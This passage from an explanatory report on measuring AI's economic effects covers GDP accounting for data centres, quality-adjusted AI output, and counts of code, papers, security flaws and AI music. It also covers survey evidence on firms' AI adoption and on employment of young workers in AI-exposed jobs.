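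These estimates are closer than they look. The contributions of 0.14 and 0.73 points are annual rates, so over the two quarters they raised the level of GDP by about 0.2%. Furman's 0.3% covers more than two years, but it excludes software and ordinary growth in computer purchases. It also allows for the investment that higher interest rates prevented. Neither estimate includes any gain from firms using AI to work better. Furman sees small signs of such a gain in the productivity figures, but calls them debatable.

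*Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1% in the first half* (Lichtenberg, 2025) reported an earlier calculation in which Furman subtracted investment in information-processing technology from growth in early 2025 and found only 0.1% left. The arithmetic is correct, but it removes spending on servers while still subtracting the imports that supplied them. Without the data-centre boom, the economy would have imported less and might have had lower interest rates, so it would have grown faster than 0.1%.

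### A firm that starts buying AI

Once a data centre is running, how its output enters GDP depends on who buys it. A household's chatbot subscription is consumption, and a subscription from abroad is an export. Developing a new model is research, which the accounts treat as investment. But when an American business buys AI services to do its work, they are an intermediate input. Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026) calculate in *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* that sales from new data centres to final users at home and abroad could soon add about as much to GDP as the investment has. This assumes the data centres stay busy and prices hold up.

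Suppose a tax-preparation firm sells $10 million of services a year, all to households, and buys nothing from other companies. It then starts paying $1 million a year for AI services, which let the same staff prepare twice as many tax returns. Competition forces it to halve its fee, so its sales stay at $10 million.

| $ million | Before AI | With AI, price index unchanged | With AI, price index halved |
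|---|---|---|---|
| Firm's sales | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Firm's value added | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| AI company's value added | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| GDP at current prices | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| GDP at the old prices | 10 | 10 | 20 |

GDP in dollars stays at $10 million in every case. Whether real GDP doubles or stays the same depends on the price index for tax preparation. If statisticians record that the fee for a return has halved, they will find twice as much output. If they use another index, such as one for general inflation, they will miss the extra returns. If the firm had bought its AI from a foreign company, GDP in dollars would have fallen to $9 million.

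Tax returns are easy to count, but consulting, design and legal advice have no obvious unit, and price indexes for them are less reliable. If the firm sold to businesses, its service would also be an intermediate input, and the gain would appear only if those businesses produced more or cut their prices.

AI features inside other products cause a similar problem. Carollo and colleagues report that software prices have risen, perhaps partly because programs now include AI. If a program's price rises from $20 to $25 a month because it can now draft documents, and the price index treats the whole increase as inflation, the accounts will record no extra output.

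### Measuring AI output from its electricity use

Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Measuring the AI Economy*, avoided having to trace sales by estimating how much AI the United States produces. They started with projections of how much electricity AI data centres use. They then used the power needs of each type of chip to work out how many hours the chips could run, and multiplied those hours by the price of renting that type of chip. Korinek also works at the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic.

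If a data centre draws 10,000 kilowatts and each chip needs 1.25 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and other equipment, it can run 8,000 chips. At a rent of $2 an hour per chip, their work is worth $16,000 an hour, or about $140 million a year.

| United States | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on AI computing ($ billion) | 37 | 90 | 219 |
| Computing capacity (millions of Nvidia H100 chips or equivalent) | 1.1 | 3.4 | 10.7 |
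| Output from running models, adjusted for quality (2023 = 1) | 1 | 39 | about 1,500 |

The last row needs a price index, because a dollar of computing produces more and better answers each year. Companies that sell access to AI models usually charge by the token, a fragment of a word. Korinek and McKelvey grouped models by their scores on standard tests (benchmarks) and followed the price of the cheapest model in each group on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. Like a hedonic index, this method holds quality constant, but it measures quality by test scores instead of a product's features.

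For a given level of capability, the price of a token fell by about 97% a year, so a dollar bought 35 times as many tokens each year. But answers became about 2.2 times as long each year, so a dollar bought 35 ÷ 2.2, or 16 times as many answers, and the price of an answer fell by about 94% a year. Spending on running models grew about 2.4-fold a year, so output grew by 2.4 × 16, or roughly 39-fold.

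Output from training new models, measured separately, grew roughly ninefold a year, because each year computing capacity tripled and better methods cut the computing needed to train a model of a given quality by about two-thirds. Combined output from running and training models was more than 20 times as large each year as the year before.

### How far the result depends on its assumptions

Nobody outside the AI companies knows how they divide their computing between training models and running them, so Korinek and McKelvey assumed an even split in every year. A different split would affect the growth rates of the two activities only if it changed over time. If the share used for running models rose from 40% to 60% in a year, output from running them would grow about 58-fold instead of 39-fold. If the share fell from 60% to 40%, output would grow about 26-fold.

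They also applied a price index for AI services to an estimate of computing costs. This is valid only if sellers' profit margins stay roughly constant. Suppose a company charges $1.50 for answers that cost it $1 to compute, and competition forces the price down to $1. The index falls by a third, although a dollar of computing produces no more answers than before. If that happened in one year, the true growth in output would be about 26-fold. But margins on running models appear modest, so they can explain only a small part of a 16-fold fall in price.

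Cost estimates suggest that 39-fold growth is near the top of the plausible range. By Korinek and McKelvey's figures, a dollar bought about 1.3 times as much computing each year. Carollo and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms make models three times more efficient each year. Together these would let a dollar produce about four times as much each year, not the 16 times implied by the price index, and output from running models would grow about ninefold a year. The price index could still be right, because small models have quickly caught up with older, larger ones, which may cut the cost of running a model faster than the cost of training one.

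The greatest uncertainty is whether benchmark scores measure what AI is worth to users. Timothy Taylor argues on his blog, Conversable Economist, that extra speed and power may be worth a lot up to a point and much less beyond it. Someone who wants an email summarized gains little from a model that can also solve hard physics problems. On the other hand, the index includes each new group of models only from the month after the group first appears, so it leaves out the gain when AI first becomes able to do something. Hedonic indexes leave out the same kind of gain for other new products.

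Korinek and McKelvey also calculated an "AI GDP". They imagined all the data centres and AI laboratories on an island that buys electricity and labour from the mainland and sells it AI services. They put the island's GDP at about $251 billion in 2025, and assuming that training took two-thirds of the computing lowers this only to about $236 billion. After adjusting for quality, they put the island's 2025 output at $31 trillion in 2023 dollars, close to the output of the whole American economy. That figure values the AI answers of 2025 at roughly 2023 prices, at which hardly anyone would have bought so many. It is better read as a measure of how fast AI companies' capacity is growing than of how much better off people are.

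Researchers estimated that if all the improvement in AI had passed into final products, real GDP growth would have been 2 percentage points higher in 2024 and 4 points higher in 2025. They call this an upper bound, and do not claim that official growth figures are far wrong today. They argue that the gains from earlier technologies were limited because they depended on people's work and attention. If AI can replace workers, its price may eventually depend on what people charge for the same work. Its price could then stop falling so quickly, and growth in AI capacity would raise measured GDP much more directly. Until then, AI may resemble computer chips, whose share of GDP stayed small for decades because prices fell almost as fast as output grew.

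### Prices per token and prices per task

Soto and colleagues decided not to publish a series for token prices because posted prices may differ from what large customers pay, and a token from one model is not equivalent to a token from another. Suppose one model costs $2 per million tokens and needs a million tokens to finish a task, while another costs $6 per million but needs only 200,000. The task costs $2 with the first model and $1.20 with the second.

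Long answers can make a task more expensive even when the price per token falls. If a model's price per token halves but it uses three times as many tokens, the task costs 50% more. A useful index would track the price of finished tasks, such as correcting an error in a program, and include the cost of failed attempts.

Input costs are easier to follow, but they do not all move in the same direction. A dollar buys far more computing power than it used to, while memory chip prices have recently risen. Soto and colleagues suggest using Korean export prices to track memory costs, because two Korean companies, Samsung and SK Hynix, supply about 70% of the world's main type of memory chip. If memory remains scarce, AI may become cheaper more slowly than it did in 2024 and 2025.

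### A separate account for AI

National accountants sometimes build a satellite account, which uses the same methods as GDP to measure an activity spread over many industries. BEA has built them for tourism and the digital economy, for example. *Measuring AI's direct contribution to US GDP*, by Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak, explains what an AI account would require. BEA would have to define AI production, find the relevant products in its detailed tables, and estimate how much of each product is AI.

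The tables have no category for AI alone, though they list three kinds of powered saw blade for woodworking. Highfill and colleagues suggest filling the gaps with chip companies' financial reports, data from private firms, and counts of workers in occupations such as data science. They warn that adding AI questions to government surveys would take many years. Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Where is AI in GDP statistics?*, urge statistical agencies to start now.

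The 2025 System of National Accounts, the handbook countries follow when they calculate GDP, makes AI a distinct type of software and recommends treating data as an asset. Coyle and Poquiz doubt that this will be enough. The handbook values data by what it cost to produce, but a set of medical images, for instance, may become more valuable when a better model learns from it, even though its cost has not changed. AI can also produce a film or an advertising jingle at almost no cost. Under the usual rules, a jingle that a company uses for several years is an asset, but valuing it by its cost would record it as worth almost nothing.

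A satellite account would measure how much AI the country produces and which industries produce it. To find out what other firms do with AI, statisticians would also need to record those firms' purchases of AI services and compare their output, prices and hours of work with those of similar firms that buy less.

### When better service lowers GDP

Even if every purchase were recorded, measured output could fall when AI makes people better off. Coyle and Poquiz describe cases in which this happens because the work AI removes was part of GDP. Charles Hulten and Leonard Nakamura call this output-saving technical change.

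Suppose a clinic charges $100 a visit and sees 1,000 patients a month. A free chatbot correctly tells 200 of them that they can treat their complaint at home. The clinic's income falls by $20,000 a month, and GDP falls with it, although those patients have received equally good advice and saved a trip. GDP recovers if the patients spend the $20,000 on something else and the clinic's staff find other work. That may take months or years, and meanwhile the drop in clinic visits would look like economic decline.

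Statisticians often value public services by what they cost to provide. If AI lets a benefits office handle the same claims with fewer staff, measured output therefore falls along with the wage bill. If the office keeps its staff and they make fewer mistakes, measured output does not change. Coyle and Poquiz recommend measuring results directly and surveying how people spend their time. For the benefits office, the results could include how many days a claim takes and what share of decisions are correct.

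### What users would need to be paid

Korinek and McKelvey's method includes free use of AI, because chips consume electricity whether or not the user pays. But it values an answer by the computing used to produce it, so an answer that helps someone avoid a costly legal mistake counts the same as a joke that took the same amount of computing.

Choice experiments come closer to measuring what users gain. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues estimated that generative AI gives consumers a surplus of $172 billion a year, which is about 0.5% of GDP and more than Furman's estimate of what the construction boom has added. If the surplus was close to zero before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, including it in GDP would have raised growth by about 0.15 percentage points a year, somewhat more than the 0.05 to 0.11 points estimated for Facebook.

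The estimate has the same weaknesses as the Facebook estimates, but researchers could repeat the experiment every year with similar groups. If the sum users demand only doubles while quality-adjusted output grows 39-fold, most of the measured improvement is worth little to them.

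## AI and counts of output: code, papers, security flaws and music

National accounts come out every three months, but some registers and platforms count new work daily. Programmers log each change they make on code-sharing sites, security researchers assign a number to each new software flaw, and music services count the tracks people upload. Several of these counts have roughly doubled since AI tools spread, while the signs of AI in productivity figures are still small. The counts treat every item as equal, whatever its importance, just as counts of telegrams included a speculator's order and a train dispatcher's on the same terms.

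### Code: more written than released

Software teams usually change a program through pull requests, proposed changes that a colleague reviews before merging. In June 2025 the technology chief of a medium-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per person within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026.

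The researchers then compared each developer's output before and after they began using AI, and removed any change that the whole company shared in a given month. By this estimate, AI raised output by 46%. Starting to use the tools raised it by about 12%, and the rest of the gain built up over months of use. The size of the gain is uncertain because developers chose when to start. Two other methods put the average gain at 14 to 18%, but they probably understate it because they attribute much of the company's rapid growth in early 2026 to the time period rather than to AI.

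Engineers who have to double a count may split one change into two. He and colleagues found little sign of this, as the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines. Extra working days explained at most a fifth of the gain, and the share of changes later reversed did not rise. But merging had become easier. The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold, so the company handed much of the reviewing to AI. People reviewed 89% of pull requests before the target and 68% by the end, and the share on which a person wrote a comment fell from 39% to 21%.

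Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed code through to the finished product. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a code-sharing site, and matched each one with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. This table gives developers' output after they adopted three generations of AI tools, as a multiple of what it would otherwise have been:

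| Lines of code | Files changed | Commits (saved sets of changes) | Pull requests | Projects worked on | Releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17.3 | 3.9 | 2.8 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.3 |

Commits rose by 180%, but releases, the versions that developers publish for others to use, rose by only 30%. The release figure leaves out the most autonomous AI agents, which cannot publish releases themselves.

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which each stage combines the output of the stage before it with human work, such as testing or reviewing. With the numbers that fit their data best, it is:

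output of a stage = (0.75 × input⁻³ + 0.25 × human work⁻³)^(−1/3)

Every quantity equals 1 before the tool arrives. The exponent of −3 corresponds to an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, so extra code is a poor replacement for human work. Autocomplete, the earliest of the three tools, raised lines of code to 3.28 times their old level. If human work stays at 1, the formula gives 1.55 times as many changed files, compared with 1.51 in the data. Applying the formula four more times, once for each later stage, gives 9% more releases, compared with an actual increase of 10%.

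In this model, even an unlimited supply of code would have raised releases by less than 10%, because people would still have had to do the rest of the work. Newer agents also edit files and open pull requests, and those that work alongside a developer raised releases by 20%, so the bottleneck is likely to move as AI takes over later stages. The researchers call the model highly stylized, and it has only two adjustable numbers, so it is better evidence that a bottleneck exists than of its exact strength.

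People also have to want the software. The number of new apps in Apple's store rose from 30,000–50,000 a month to about 100,000 by April 2026, and new extensions for the Chrome browser more than doubled. But the ratings and downloads that each month's new apps received in their first three months did not rise. The share of new Apple apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%. The extra apps may be poor, or people may have no more time than before to discover and use them.

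Store figures also miss some useful software. A company's internal tools never appear there, and an app that someone builds to organize a family's medical appointments may be worth having even with four users. Counts of packages on public registries are similarly hard to interpret. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) reports that after coding agents arrived in February 2025, the growth of new packages rose to 23% on PyPI, the main registry for Python, and 123% on crates.io, its counterpart for Rust. It cautions that these figures do not establish how much more usable software people have made, or whether agents caused the increase.

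### Papers and proofs

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, had 1,665 submissions on its public list for 2027, up from about 800 for previous editions. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), its program committee writes that AI has made it much easier to produce papers on important problems without understanding them. The committee limited each author to five submissions, published the submissions with their authors' names, and required a video of an author explaining the work. These rules should discourage submissions, so the doubling probably understates how much easier papers have become to write.

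More papers mean more knowledge only if they are correct, contain something new, and someone understands them well enough to use them. Reviewers normally check correctness, and they are as scarce at conferences as in software companies. In the autumn of 2026, some results came with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October, and in November Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI-written proof that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the famous P versus NP problem. Both problems had been open for decades. Anyone can confirm that these proofs are correct without trusting a reviewer.

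A count of papers would badly misrepresent the first of these results. The hypothesis was that a certain logic problem takes exponential time to solve, and many papers had assumed it to show that other problems are hard. Their theorems are still valid, but the assumption is now known to be false, so they no longer give any reason to think those problems are hard. Anthropic published its own refutation, and other researchers posted simpler proofs within days, as the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow described in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). The count therefore rose by several papers for one discovery, while still including the older papers that the discovery had undermined.

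A proof checker can confirm that a theorem is correct, but not that it is worth knowing, so an AI system could produce a million correct but useless theorems. Researchers had listed these two problems as important long before AI solved them, which makes their solution much stronger evidence of progress than a rise in submissions. A list of open problems drawn up in advance is therefore a good measure of progress, but only in fields that can state their problems this exactly.

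### Security flaws: found, attacked and fixed

The public register of software flaws gives each one a number, known as a CVE. The security company VulnCheck counted 100,222 CVEs for 2026 by 13 November, according to KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026), and another tracker counted 97,664 the next morning. The second tracker's count had doubled from its 2025 total of 48,150 with almost seven weeks of the year left. Google's researchers counted 5,045 new flaws in January and 10,740 in August, according to Greig's *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month* (2026).

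Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to people searching code with AI. The timing fits, but the register can't be used to confirm it, because people who report flaws don't have to name their tools. By the middle of the year, VulnCheck could attribute the discovery of 1,061 flaws to AI, a small fraction of the total. Some of the growth has nothing to do with AI. According to Zero Day Clock, a public tracker, more organizations can now issue CVE numbers, so the register includes flaws that would once have gone unnumbered.

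Attackers have used 1,363 of this year's flaws, or about 1.4%, and VulnCheck describes that share as stable. A stable share of a doubled total would still mean twice as many attacked flaws. The share also depends on what one counts. VulnCheck added 884 flaws of any age to its list of exploited ones in 2025, equal to 1.8% of that year's new flaws. But attackers used only 422, or 0.9%, of the flaws published in 2025 before the year ended, according to CyberScoop's *Vulnerabilities grew like weeds in 2025*.

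Counting over a fixed period after publication avoids this problem. In the first half of 2026, about 200 flaws joined the list within 31 days of publication, in line with 194 in 2025 and 196 in 2024, according to VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026). Quick attacks had not increased even though many more flaws were public. The flaws AI finds are not all harmless, since attackers had used 14 of the 1,061 credited to AI, or 1.3%, about the same rate as for all flaws. A likelier explanation is that attackers have limited time and already had more flaws than they needed. That could change as they use AI themselves. The median time between a flaw's publication and the first known attack fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026.

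Finding a flaw makes nobody safer until someone fixes it. In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gives companies and open-source projects access to its Mythos model to search important software for flaws. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) gives Anthropic's figures for 2 November:

| Flaws that Anthropic's models reported | Number |
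|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 |
| Candidates that outside experts had reviewed | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
| Marked as fixed | 217 |

Experts had reviewed only a sixth of the candidate flaws, and maintainers had fixed about 4% of those reported to them. VulnCheck noted in a critical review, *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), that Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 candidates but only 15 fixes since September.

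The true number of fixes is probably higher. At the end of November EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reported 629 confirmed patches, still only 12% of the same 5,087 flaws. Because that total had not changed, much of the difference may come from how Anthropic records a fix rather than from four weeks of repairs. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) adds that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco quietly repair the flaws they find in their own products, and that the public record leaves those out.

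The proportion of useful reports also depends on who judges them. Outside experts confirmed 94% of the candidates they reviewed. Anthropic also runs a scanner that sends unreviewed reports to open-source projects that ask for them. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, decided that 19 of the 34 published reports they received were not security flaws. The two groups judged different samples, but the curl figure is closer to the experience of a volunteer who has to read the reports.

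### Music that few people play

Deezer, a French streaming service, began detecting fully AI-generated tracks in January 2025, when it received about 10,000 a day. The figures below are the company's own, as reported by WIPO for April 2025, Music Business Worldwide's *Nearly a third of all tracks uploaded to Deezer* for September, a Deezer (2025) statement for November, and Music In Africa's *AI-generated music surges on Deezer as synthetic uploads spike sharply* for 2026. Dividing the daily number of AI-generated tracks by their share of uploads gives total daily uploads, and subtracting the AI-generated tracks from that total gives the number of other tracks.

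| Uploads to Deezer per day | Apr 2025 | Sept 2025 | Nov 2025 | Jan 2026 | Apr 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-generated tracks | 20,000 | 30,000 | 50,000 | 60,000 | 75,000 |
| Share of all uploads | 18% | 28% | 34% | 39% | 44% |
| Other tracks (calculated) | 91,000 | 77,000 | 97,000 | 94,000 | 95,000 |

AI tracks have so far added to the music that people upload rather than replaced it, since the number of non-AI tracks in April 2026 was about the same as a year earlier. Deezer announced in *AI music toggle lets users filter content* that it was receiving nearly 90,000 AI tracks a day by October 2026.

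Few people listen to AI tracks. In April 2026 they made up 1 to 3% of streams on Deezer, and the company judged about 85% of those streams to be fraudulent. Genuine listening to AI tracks was therefore between 0.15 and 0.45% of all streams. Comparing this with their 44% share of uploads is too harsh, because listeners choose from decades of older music, and a day's new uploads of any kind account for little of what they play. Deezer also keeps AI tracks out of its recommendations. A fairer test would compare AI tracks with other tracks by unknown musicians uploaded on the same day.

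Fraud explains why people upload music that nobody wants to hear. Suppose a service shares €1 million a month among musicians for 100 million plays, or one cent per play. Someone uploads 10,000 AI tracks and uses bots to play them 5 million times. If the service does not notice, the same €1 million now covers 105 million plays, and the fraudster collects about €48,000 that would have gone to other musicians. Uploads and streams have both risen, but subscribers pay the same and hear nothing new. Deezer withholds royalties for plays it identifies as fraudulent. SoundGuys' *Nearly half of all new music uploaded to Deezer is AI-generated* (2026) reported in April that Deezer was the only streaming service that labelled AI music and published figures. Nobody can therefore say whether its experience is typical.

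### Made, accepted and used

It makes sense to compare how much people and AI systems produce with how much of it is accepted and how much is used over the same period. If all three rise together, AI is probably having a real effect. If only production rises, AI has made producing things easier, which matters to those who sort through the results but may do little for anyone else.

A conference with room for 200 talks will accept 200 papers whether it receives 800 or 1,665, so the number it accepts cannot show whether good work has increased. Measures of use can also mislead, because they can fall while use grows. *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (2026) argues that when programmers let AI choose and install open-source software, they engage less directly with the projects. A project's website could then lose visitors while more programs depend on its code.

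Fraud and empty entries mostly inflate the first count. VulnCheck's researchers search GitHub for code that attacks known flaws, and Peterson (2026) reports in *Death By 20,000 PoCs* that they most often reject an entry because it contains no such code.

Rule changes can raise or lower a count. ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, now limits authors to 20 submissions each, or one if they have never published at a major conference in the field. Its submissions could therefore fall even if researchers write as many papers as before. In October 2026, curl's maintainers stopped accepting private reports of minor flaws and asked people to post them publicly, which may change how many flaws receive an identifying number.

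A change in when flaws are published can temporarily raise the count even if the number found stays the same. Anthropic announced in *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) that it would cut the time it waits before publishing a serious flaw from 90 days to 30. Suppose a company finds 100 serious flaws every month and publishes each one when its waiting period ends. Cutting the wait from three months to one makes 200 extra flaws public during the changeover, after which the monthly figure returns to 100. Anthropic plans to make the change in January 2027, so part of any jump in the register early that year will reflect the new schedule.

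## AI in firms and jobs: adoption, hiring and productivity

If AI is changing the economy, people should start using it first, then firms should reorganize work around it, then hiring should change, and output per hour should rise last. Soto and colleagues arrange their indicators in much the same order. By late 2026 there was plenty of evidence of use and some evidence that firms were hiring fewer young people for jobs AI can do, but hardly any sign of AI in the productivity of whole industries.

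### Which firms use AI

The main record of AI use by American firms is the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey. The Bureau sends it to about 200,000 businesses every two weeks, and since September 2023 it has asked whether they used AI in the previous two weeks. The share that said yes rose from 3.7% at first to about 10% by late 2025, according to Tabarrok (2026) in *AI and Employment*.

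In November 2025 the Bureau stopped asking about AI used "in producing goods or services" and began asking about "any of its business functions", and the share of firms reporting AI use jumped. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a consultancy's table of the Bureau's figures, gives 17.3% for November 2025, 24.6% for early October 2026 and 25.0% for the two weeks to 1 November. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) found that the new wording raised the reported rate by 47% in professional services and by 159% in manufacturing. Manufacturers probably used AI mostly in their offices, which the old question left out.

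The Bureau changed the question again on 19 October 2026, after an executive order renamed AI. It now asks businesses whether they use "Super Intelligence or SI" (Willison, *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, 2026). The share reporting use dipped to 24.2% and then recovered, which is normal variation between surveys. The share who say they do not know whether they use it rose from 10 or 11% in late 2025 to 13.9%, according to IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (2026). Nobody has shown that the new name caused this increase.

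Small movements in this series can mislead. In September 2025 the investment firm Apollo published a chart in which AI use among companies with at least 250 employees had slipped from about 14% to 12%, and big firms seemed to be losing interest. When Willison updated the chart a year later, use among these companies under the broader question had risen from about 30% in February 2026 to 40.7% in October.

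Use also varies widely by industry. In the spring of 2026, about 40% of firms in the information sector used AI, compared with 34% in finance and insurance and 14% in retail, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026).

Firms have become better at predicting their own use of AI. A Bureau of Economic Analysis working paper, reported by TechInformed, compared firms' expectations with what happened six months later. In the autumn of 2023, firms expected the share using AI to grow by more than a quarter, and it grew by 14%. At the end of 2025, just over 20% expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21% were.

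### Why estimates range from 18% to 78%

Other surveys from the same months give much higher figures. Allen compared the Census figures with those from the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta's survey of business executives and from a separate household survey of workers about generative AI, which produces text, images or code. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026), in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, also calculated a version of the Census figure that gives more weight to firms with more employees.

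| United States, around the end of 2025 | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Firms that use AI (Census Bureau) | 18% |
| The same, weighted by employment | 32% |
| Workers who use generative AI at work (household survey) | 41% |
| Workforce at firms that use language models (executives) | 54% |
| Workforce at firms that use any AI (executives) | 78% |

Estimates of AI adoption depend on whether firms are weighted by employment, because workers are concentrated in large firms. Only 0.9% of American firms have 250 or more employees, but those firms employ 56% of workers. Suppose a town has 99 firms with 10 workers each and one with 1,000, and that the big firm and 20 of the small ones use AI. Then 21% of firms use AI, and 60% of workers have an employer that does. If a third of the workers in those firms use AI themselves, 20% of all workers in the town use it.

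Allen considers differences of this kind the most important reason for the disagreement. But weighting by employment raises the Census figure only from 18% to 32%, which closes less than a quarter of the gap with the executives' 78%. Much of the remaining gap probably comes from who answers and how they interpret the question. Businesses that have answered the Census Bureau for years may still think it is interested only in substantial uses. Senior executives may feel pressure to report that their firms use AI, and a manager filling in a government form may not know whether colleagues use it.

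Payment records avoid faulty survey answers but have other flaws. Ramp, which provides business payment cards, tracks which of its customers pay AI companies. More than half did in September 2026, according to FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026). This measure should be too low because it misses free tools and AI features inside other software. But it is twice the Census figure, so Ramp's customers are evidently not typical firms.

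AI companies also have logs of how people use their products. The Anthropic Economic Index matches conversations with the company's Claude models to the tasks that make up each occupation. It shows that use is concentrated in software development, technical writing and analysis. It also separates automation, in which people hand over a whole task, from augmentation, in which they work on it with the AI. These logs are more detailed than surveys, but they include only one company's users and, like counts of telegrams, do not measure the value of each use.

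### How much people use it

In the household survey of November 2025, 41% of workers used generative AI at work, but only 12% had used it every day in the previous week. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. It found that 69% of firms used AI and that more than two thirds of the executives used it themselves, for an average of 1.5 hours a week. Soto and colleagues report that another survey of executives, by Salome Baslandze and colleagues, also suggests that use is shallow even where many firms have adopted AI.

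These figures are about a year old, and models have since become much better at working alone. That also makes hours of use a worse measure, because a programmer might spend ten minutes instructing an AI agent that then works for the rest of the day, and a survey of the programmer's time would record only the ten minutes.

### What firms report has changed

Firms get little from a new technology until they change how they work, as was the case with electric motors and databases. The Census Bureau now asks firms whether they have trained staff, changed workflows or bought other equipment because of AI, and which of 15 business functions use it. The answers should eventually show whether firms are reorganizing or just giving staff a new program.

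Job advertisements provide some evidence of reorganization. Guy Lichtinger and Seyed Mahdi Hosseini Maasoum studied American résumés and job postings, and their results appear in the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026). They found that, within the same occupation, employers increasingly left the tasks that generative AI can do out of their junior postings, a change that would not show up in a count of job titles.

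Most firms report that AI has had no effect on jobs. The Census Bureau has twice asked businesses how AI had affected their total employment over the previous six months. In the winter of 2025–26, 2.3% reported an increase, 2.0% a decrease and 95.7% no change. The answers two years earlier, when far fewer firms used AI, were almost the same. In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, which asked about the previous three years, more than 90% of executives reported no effect on employment and 89% reported no effect on sales per employee.

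Each firm counts equally in these answers, so a restaurant has the same weight as a bank with 100,000 staff. The answers also depend on a manager estimating what employment would have been without AI, which is hard if the firm advertised fewer jobs in a quiet year.

The same executives expected larger effects over the next three years. On average they predicted that AI would raise productivity at their firms by 1.4% and output by 0.8%, and cut employment by 0.7%, equivalent to about 1.75 million jobs in the four countries. American employees expected AI to raise employment at their firms by 0.5%. Executives know more about their firms' plans than employees do, but they may have been repeating what they had read about AI.

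### Jobs that nobody was hired to do

A firm can cut jobs without dismissing anyone. Suppose it has 100 junior analysts, a quarter of whom leave each year, and it normally hires 25 to replace them. If AI leads it to hire only 15 a year, it has 90 analysts after one year, about 83 after two and 77 after three. Almost a quarter of the jobs have gone without a layoff or an announcement. The people who would have filled them work elsewhere and don't know that AI played a part. Like the second railway track that the telegraph made unnecessary, these jobs can be detected only by comparing what exists with what would otherwise have existed.

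One way to make that comparison for a whole country is to extend the pre-pandemic growth of white-collar employment to the present and subtract the actual number of jobs. The result depends heavily on the assumed growth rate. Suppose a group of 50 million jobs had been growing by 1.5% a year. Extending that trend for seven years predicts about 1.9 million more jobs than a 1% trend would, so half a point in the assumed rate could create or remove a shortfall of that size. The shortfall would also include any jobs lost because of high interest rates or overhiring during the pandemic.

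### Young workers in exposed jobs

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used records from ADP, which runs the payroll for about one in six American workers. They ranked occupations by AI exposure, the degree to which AI can do their tasks, and tracked employment by age and exposure before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022.

By September 2025, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI had fallen by 16% relative to less exposed ones. Experienced workers showed no such decline. The estimate controls for changes that affected a whole firm. If a bank cut all its staff by a tenth, for example, it would lose young programmers and young security guards at the same rate, so the cut would not be counted as an effect of AI.

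In August 2026 the economists published an update, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed occupations therefore fell 19% relative to the others (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). This gap had been 15% a year earlier. Roughly half of it is growth that the exposed occupations missed, and most of the adjustment came from reduced hiring.

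The affected occupations are those one would expect from AI companies' logs. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries Dashboard*, which updates the figures monthly, shows large falls in employment among young software developers and customer service representatives, while employment of older workers in the same jobs grew. Among home health aides, whose work is mostly physical and personal, employment grew most for the youngest workers. Declines in young workers' employment were mainly in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks, and there was no clear pattern in those where people use it to augment their work.

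Even a gap of 19% is hard to see in national figures. Workers aged 22 to 25 made up only 7.4% of employment in the payroll sample, and just under three fifths of them were in the two most exposed groups. The shortfall is therefore slightly less than 1% of all jobs, spread over three and a half years.

### Is AI the cause?

Interest rates rose steeply in 2022 and 2023, at about the time ChatGPT appeared, and many software companies had hired heavily during the pandemic. Higher rates or a correction of that earlier hiring could have reduced hiring of young programmers even without AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap kept widening until mid-2026, well after interest rates had peaked, and that it remains when they exclude technology firms. By November 2022, the relative position of exposed young workers had already returned to about its pre-pandemic level. It then fell below that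 level, which a correction of pandemic hiring alone would not explain.

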